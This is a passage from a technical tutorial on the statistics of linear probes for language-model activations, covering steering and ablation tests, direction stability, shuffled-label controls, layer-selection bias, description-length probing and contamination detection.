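The researcher then tested whether the model uses the information. They computed the difference of class means at layer 40 from half of the prompts and rescaled it to length 1. While the model answered the other half, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations. Without this, the model asked for clarification in 40% of its responses. The largest addition in one direction raised the rate to 86%, and the largest in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%. Smaller additions gave rates in between, in the expected order. The largest additions were nearly as long as the median activation at that layer (12 versus 12.1).

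Removing the direction from the activations at all 80 layers cut the requests for clarification from 21 of 50 to 9. With the two halves of the data swapped, the number fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 requests in the first case and 23 in the second.

Removing a direction gives evidence about whether the model uses it, which no probe score can provide. However, the random direction is a weak control because it contains, on average, only 1/8,192 of the variance of the activations, so removing it changes them very little. A stronger control would remove the difference of means for shuffled labels, which tends to lie along directions of high variance, as the real one may. In addition, the intervention tested the difference of means, not the weights of the logistic probe that scored 0.866.

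### How stable the direction is

The researcher fitted the direction separately on each half, and the two results had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Ridge-regularized directions fitted on the same halves had a similarity of only 0.29. The halves have no prompts in common, so shared examples can't inflate these numbers the way they can when a researcher repeatedly drops a fifth of the data.

Both rules ranked held-out prompts about equally well, with an average AUC of 0.925 for the difference of means and 0.935 for the ridge fit. Optimizing over all the training activations, not just the class centers, can improve separation, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. But it also lets the probe put weight on weak directions that are hard to estimate well from 50 examples.

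A cosine similarity should be compared with the similarity expected by chance. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01, which is what the paper found for its random control. But if the variance is concentrated in a few directions, two differences of means fitted to shuffled labels both tend to lie along those directions. Their similarity then averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio, which gives 0.32 for a ratio of 10. A similarity of 0.82 would still rarely arise by chance, but it would be far less remarkable than the comparison with 0.01 suggests.

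The ordinary cosine can also make two probes look more different than they are. With standard deviations of 20 and 0.1 along two coordinates, as in the earlier example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but give almost identical scores. A covariance-weighted cosine takes this into account:

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv),

where w and v are the two weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is above 0.9999 in the example.

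*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used the weighted cosine to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of true and false statements would work on another. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across domains, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) used the same formula, for the same reason, to measure how stable its directions were over five refits.

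The two ridge probes may therefore agree on most prompts despite the 0.29. That number matters more for steering, because adding a weight vector to an activation also adds the vector's poorly estimated components. The difference of means is the better choice for steering here. However, even a perfectly stable direction could represent vagueness, since both halves of the data contain vague prompts.

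### Shuffling the whole procedure

A run with shuffled labels has to repeat every step that used the real labels. If the researcher uses the real labels to choose the penalty, the layer or the set of coordinates, and shuffles them only for the final fit, the shuffled score leaves out the advantage she gained from those choices.

In the Llama study, each layer has its own p-value, and 200 shuffles can't give one below 0.005. Correcting for the 20 layers raises that minimum to 0.1. The researcher could avoid this correction by applying each shuffle to all the layers, recording the best score, and comparing the real peak with the 200 best scores. The null distribution would then account for the choice of layer. For a peak of 0.866, this would probably not change the conclusion, because the best score among 20 independent layers would average only about 0.60 if the predictions were coin tosses.

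Shuffling the labels also measures the chance level when it is not obvious. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used a probe to locate a vector injected into a model's activations. The probe was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% after label shuffling. *Where meaning lives* (2026) used ridge regression to predict human ratings of words, and measured success by R², the share of variance explained. With permuted ratings, R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, because a regression fitted to noise predicts new ratings worse than the plain average does. Taking zero as the chance level would therefore understate how much some of the probes had learned.

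The shuffles must also preserve any dependence between examples. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested probes on pairs of puzzles that had the same two possible answers but opposite correct ones. A probe that always gives different answers to the two puzzles gets either both right or both wrong, so without any information it succeeds on half of the pairs, rather than the quarter expected from independent guesses. Sion found this problem by simulating uninformative strategies. The revised test used accuracy on single puzzles and randomized the results by family of related puzzles, not one puzzle at a time.

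### Test-set error and the choice of layer

On 60 test examples, the accuracy of a probe at chance has a standard deviation of √(0.25/60), or 6.5 percentage points. If a probe gets 48 of the 60 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 68% to 88%.

Choosing the best layer makes small test sets more misleading. The largest of 32 independent normal variables lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above their mean. If a researcher tests a probe at 32 layers on 60 examples and reports the best score, that score would therefore average about 63% even if no layer contained any signal. With 1,000 test examples, it would average about 53%.

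Real layers aren't independent, because each adds to the same residual stream, so neighboring activations are similar. The bias from choosing among them is therefore smaller, and we can measure it. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model and divided the words into three groups. For each test group, it chose the layer with the best accuracy on the other two. The resulting scores averaged 0.1 to 1.9 points below those at the best layer, depending on the task. In the Llama study, the scores from layer 36 onward are within about 4 points of each other, so choosing the peak can't have mattered much there either.

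The effect is larger when researchers test a probe on a new kind of text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts written in textbook style and tested them on other styles. The average loss in AUROC was 0.095 when the researchers chose the best layer for each style separately, and 0.160 when they chose the layer using only textbook examples, as they would have to for an unseen style.

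Selection can also favor a score based on very few examples. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, chose its layers by balanced accuracy on validation data. In one comparison, 3,491 of 10,000 random resamples of that data contained only one class. A class goes missing that often only if it comes from a single example or group of related examples. The paper warns that its figures for the selected layer are not independent confirmation, and it kept a final test set out of both probe evaluation and layer selection.

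Sion went further and registered the analysis in advance. Sion used the development data to compare 17 layers, two probe sizes, four penalties and three random seeds, 408 fits in total, then froze the chosen probe and evaluated it once on sealed test data. By contrast, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* openly states that it chose the setting for its main analysis after looking at the results of a sweep. That hardly matters for a gap as large as 83.1% against 12.0%, but it could for a gap of a few points.

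### Learning curves and description length

Two probes with the same final accuracy may have needed very different numbers of examples to reach it. A *learning curve* plots held-out accuracy against training set size, and it rises early when the relationship between activations and labels is strong and simple.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reduced the whole curve to one number. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label probability p, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ p bits. The label takes almost no bits when the probe is confident and correct, one bit when p is 1/2, and many bits when the probe is confident and wrong.

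Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so he and Alice train it as she sends the labels. She sends the first block uncompressed, and both train the same probe on it. She then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, they retrain on both blocks, and they repeat this until she has sent all the labels. The total number of bits she sends is the *online code length*.

For example, suppose Alice has 320 labels of each of two properties, and that the probe ends up equally good on both.

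| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Property A, bits per label | Property B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 160 | 160 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total bits | | 170 | 206 |

Property A has the shorter code because the probe learned it from fewer labels. Random labels would take at least 320 bits on average. The probe could fit each block perfectly after receiving its labels, but that would not help Alice send the next block.

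Cover's count leads to the same conclusion about training accuracy. If Bob knows that the labels are linearly separable, Alice only needs to tell him which separable labeling is correct, which takes log₂ C(N, d + 1) bits for a probe with a bias. If N is at most d + 1, all 2^N labelings are separable, so the message takes N bits, the same as sending the labels directly. At the capacity of 2(d + 1) examples, separability shortens the message by one bit.

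Voita and Titov tested description length on ELMo using Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives every word an arbitrary tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table compares real part-of-speech tags with arbitrary ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, arbitrary tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
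| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, but the code for the arbitrary tags was much longer. Code length also varied less than accuracy. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed and less accurate with another, but the ranking of the layers by code length was consistent.

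They also tried a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well, using more bits for weights that need more precision. Minimizing the total code length removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, the two hidden layers shrank to 33 and 49 units for real tags but only to 214 and 137 for arbitrary ones. The two codes gave similar lengths, so the same regularity in the data seems to let a probe learn from few examples and stay small.

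Pimentel and colleagues asked for a precise notion of how easy information is to extract, and code length is a good candidate. But it depends on the fitting rule and, with a few hundred examples, on the order in which Alice sends them. A short code also doesn't show which property the probe has learned. Even the arbitrary tags at layer 1 took only a tenth of the roughly 5,100 kilobits needed without a probe, because the same words kept recurring. In the Llama study, vagueness could be just as easy to learn as the model's upcoming response.

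### Separability in fewer dimensions

A perfect training fit regains its value if the researcher first reduces the number of dimensions without using the labels. Suppose she has 300 examples, keeps the 20 directions in which the activations vary most, and finds a hyperplane that separates the classes perfectly. With the bias, the probe has 21 weights. If the labels were random, the probability of this would be

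C(300, 21)/2^300 ≈ 7 × 10^−60.

In the original 4,096 dimensions, it would be 1. The calculation doesn't require the activations to be in general position, because a special arrangement can only lower the number of separable labelings.

The fit doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the best hyperplane misclassifies 15 of the 300 examples. The labeling then differs from a separable one in 15 places, and there are about 8 × 10^24 ways to choose at most 15 examples to flip. Random labels would therefore come this close to separability with probability at most 6 × 10^−35.

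The labels must not influence which directions the researcher keeps. If she uses them to pick the best 20 of the 4,096 coordinates, there are about 7 × 10^53 possible sets, and multiplying by this number raises the bound on the probability of separating random labels to about 5 × 10^−6. For 25 coordinates, the same bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. If she can use the labels to choose any direction, she can pick the one that separates the full activations, so a single dimension is enough for any labels.

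If a probe fails to separate the classes in 20 dimensions, that is only weak evidence that the property is absent, because the reduction may have discarded the direction that encodes it.

Saglam and colleagues studied 11 language models on texts from six scientific topics. They found that high-level semantic information lies in low-dimensional subspaces and that the topics are linearly separable, especially in deeper layers. Separating many more than 2k texts within a k-dimensional subspace chosen without labels practically rules out chance. Separation in the full space is weaker evidence, because a hyperplane there could separate a few thousand texts however they were labeled.

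Ruling out chance doesn't explain why the topics are separable. Texts about different sciences use different words, so a classifier that only counts words would separate many of them too.

### Differences between the texts themselves

The clearest examples of this problem come from attempts to detect *contamination*, which occurs when a model was trained on questions from a benchmark later used to test it. A researcher can train a probe to distinguish suspect questions from questions the model can't have seen, but the probe will use any difference between the two sets. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of about 0.856 on WikiMIA, a data set of older and newer Wikipedia texts, for a classifier that never used the model under test.

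Subtracting a control classifier's accuracy from the probe's gives a corrected score, called *excess separability*, but this score can depend heavily on the size of the control. Braun's control used word vectors, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length, and the probabilities that an unrelated model gave to the text. In simulations without any contamination, the test gave false alarms 3% of the time when the control had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With the same number of examples, the larger control had more weights to estimate and predicted less well, which made the probe look better by comparison.

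Braun therefore tested how the probe's accuracy changes across layers. If we multiply the accuracies by weights that add up to zero and sum the results, any constant subtracted from all the accuracies cancels out, including the accuracy of the control. This also means the test can't detect a signal that is equally strong at every layer.

Surface differences can also be easier to read at some layers than at others. To estimate this effect, Braun took questions that the model had never seen, divided them into two groups that differed in a surface feature, and trained probes to tell the groups apart. On WikiMIA, the accuracy of these *placebo* probes varied by up to 29 points across layers and peaked in the middle. So the rise from 0.63 to 0.87 in the Llama study does not by itself show that the model was forming a decision.

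The full test subtracts the placebo result and compares the remainder with results from shuffled labels, refitting the probe for each shuffle. Braun used ridge regression, where the predictions are a fixed matrix times the list of labels. Because Braun computed that matrix only once, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds instead of an estimated 1.9 hours.

Braun then applied the test to a model whose developers had put a random half of a benchmark's questions into its training data. The randomization left almost no surface difference between the halves, and a classifier without access to the model scored between 0.508 and 0.515. One of four comparisons gave p = 0.0075, but it involved questions the model had seen 7 times, while the comparisons with 50 repetitions were not significant. The placebo correction also varied more between random splits than the shuffled results did. When Braun included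 that variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and Braun reported no contamination.

A text baseline can also show that a probe misses information in the prompt. In Sion's main experiment, a model chose between two routes through a small graph, and a probe was used to look for a particular state on the route it rejected. On the sealed test data, the probe was right on both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, slightly below the 2.8% expected from random picks. A classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice was right on both 19.5% of the time.
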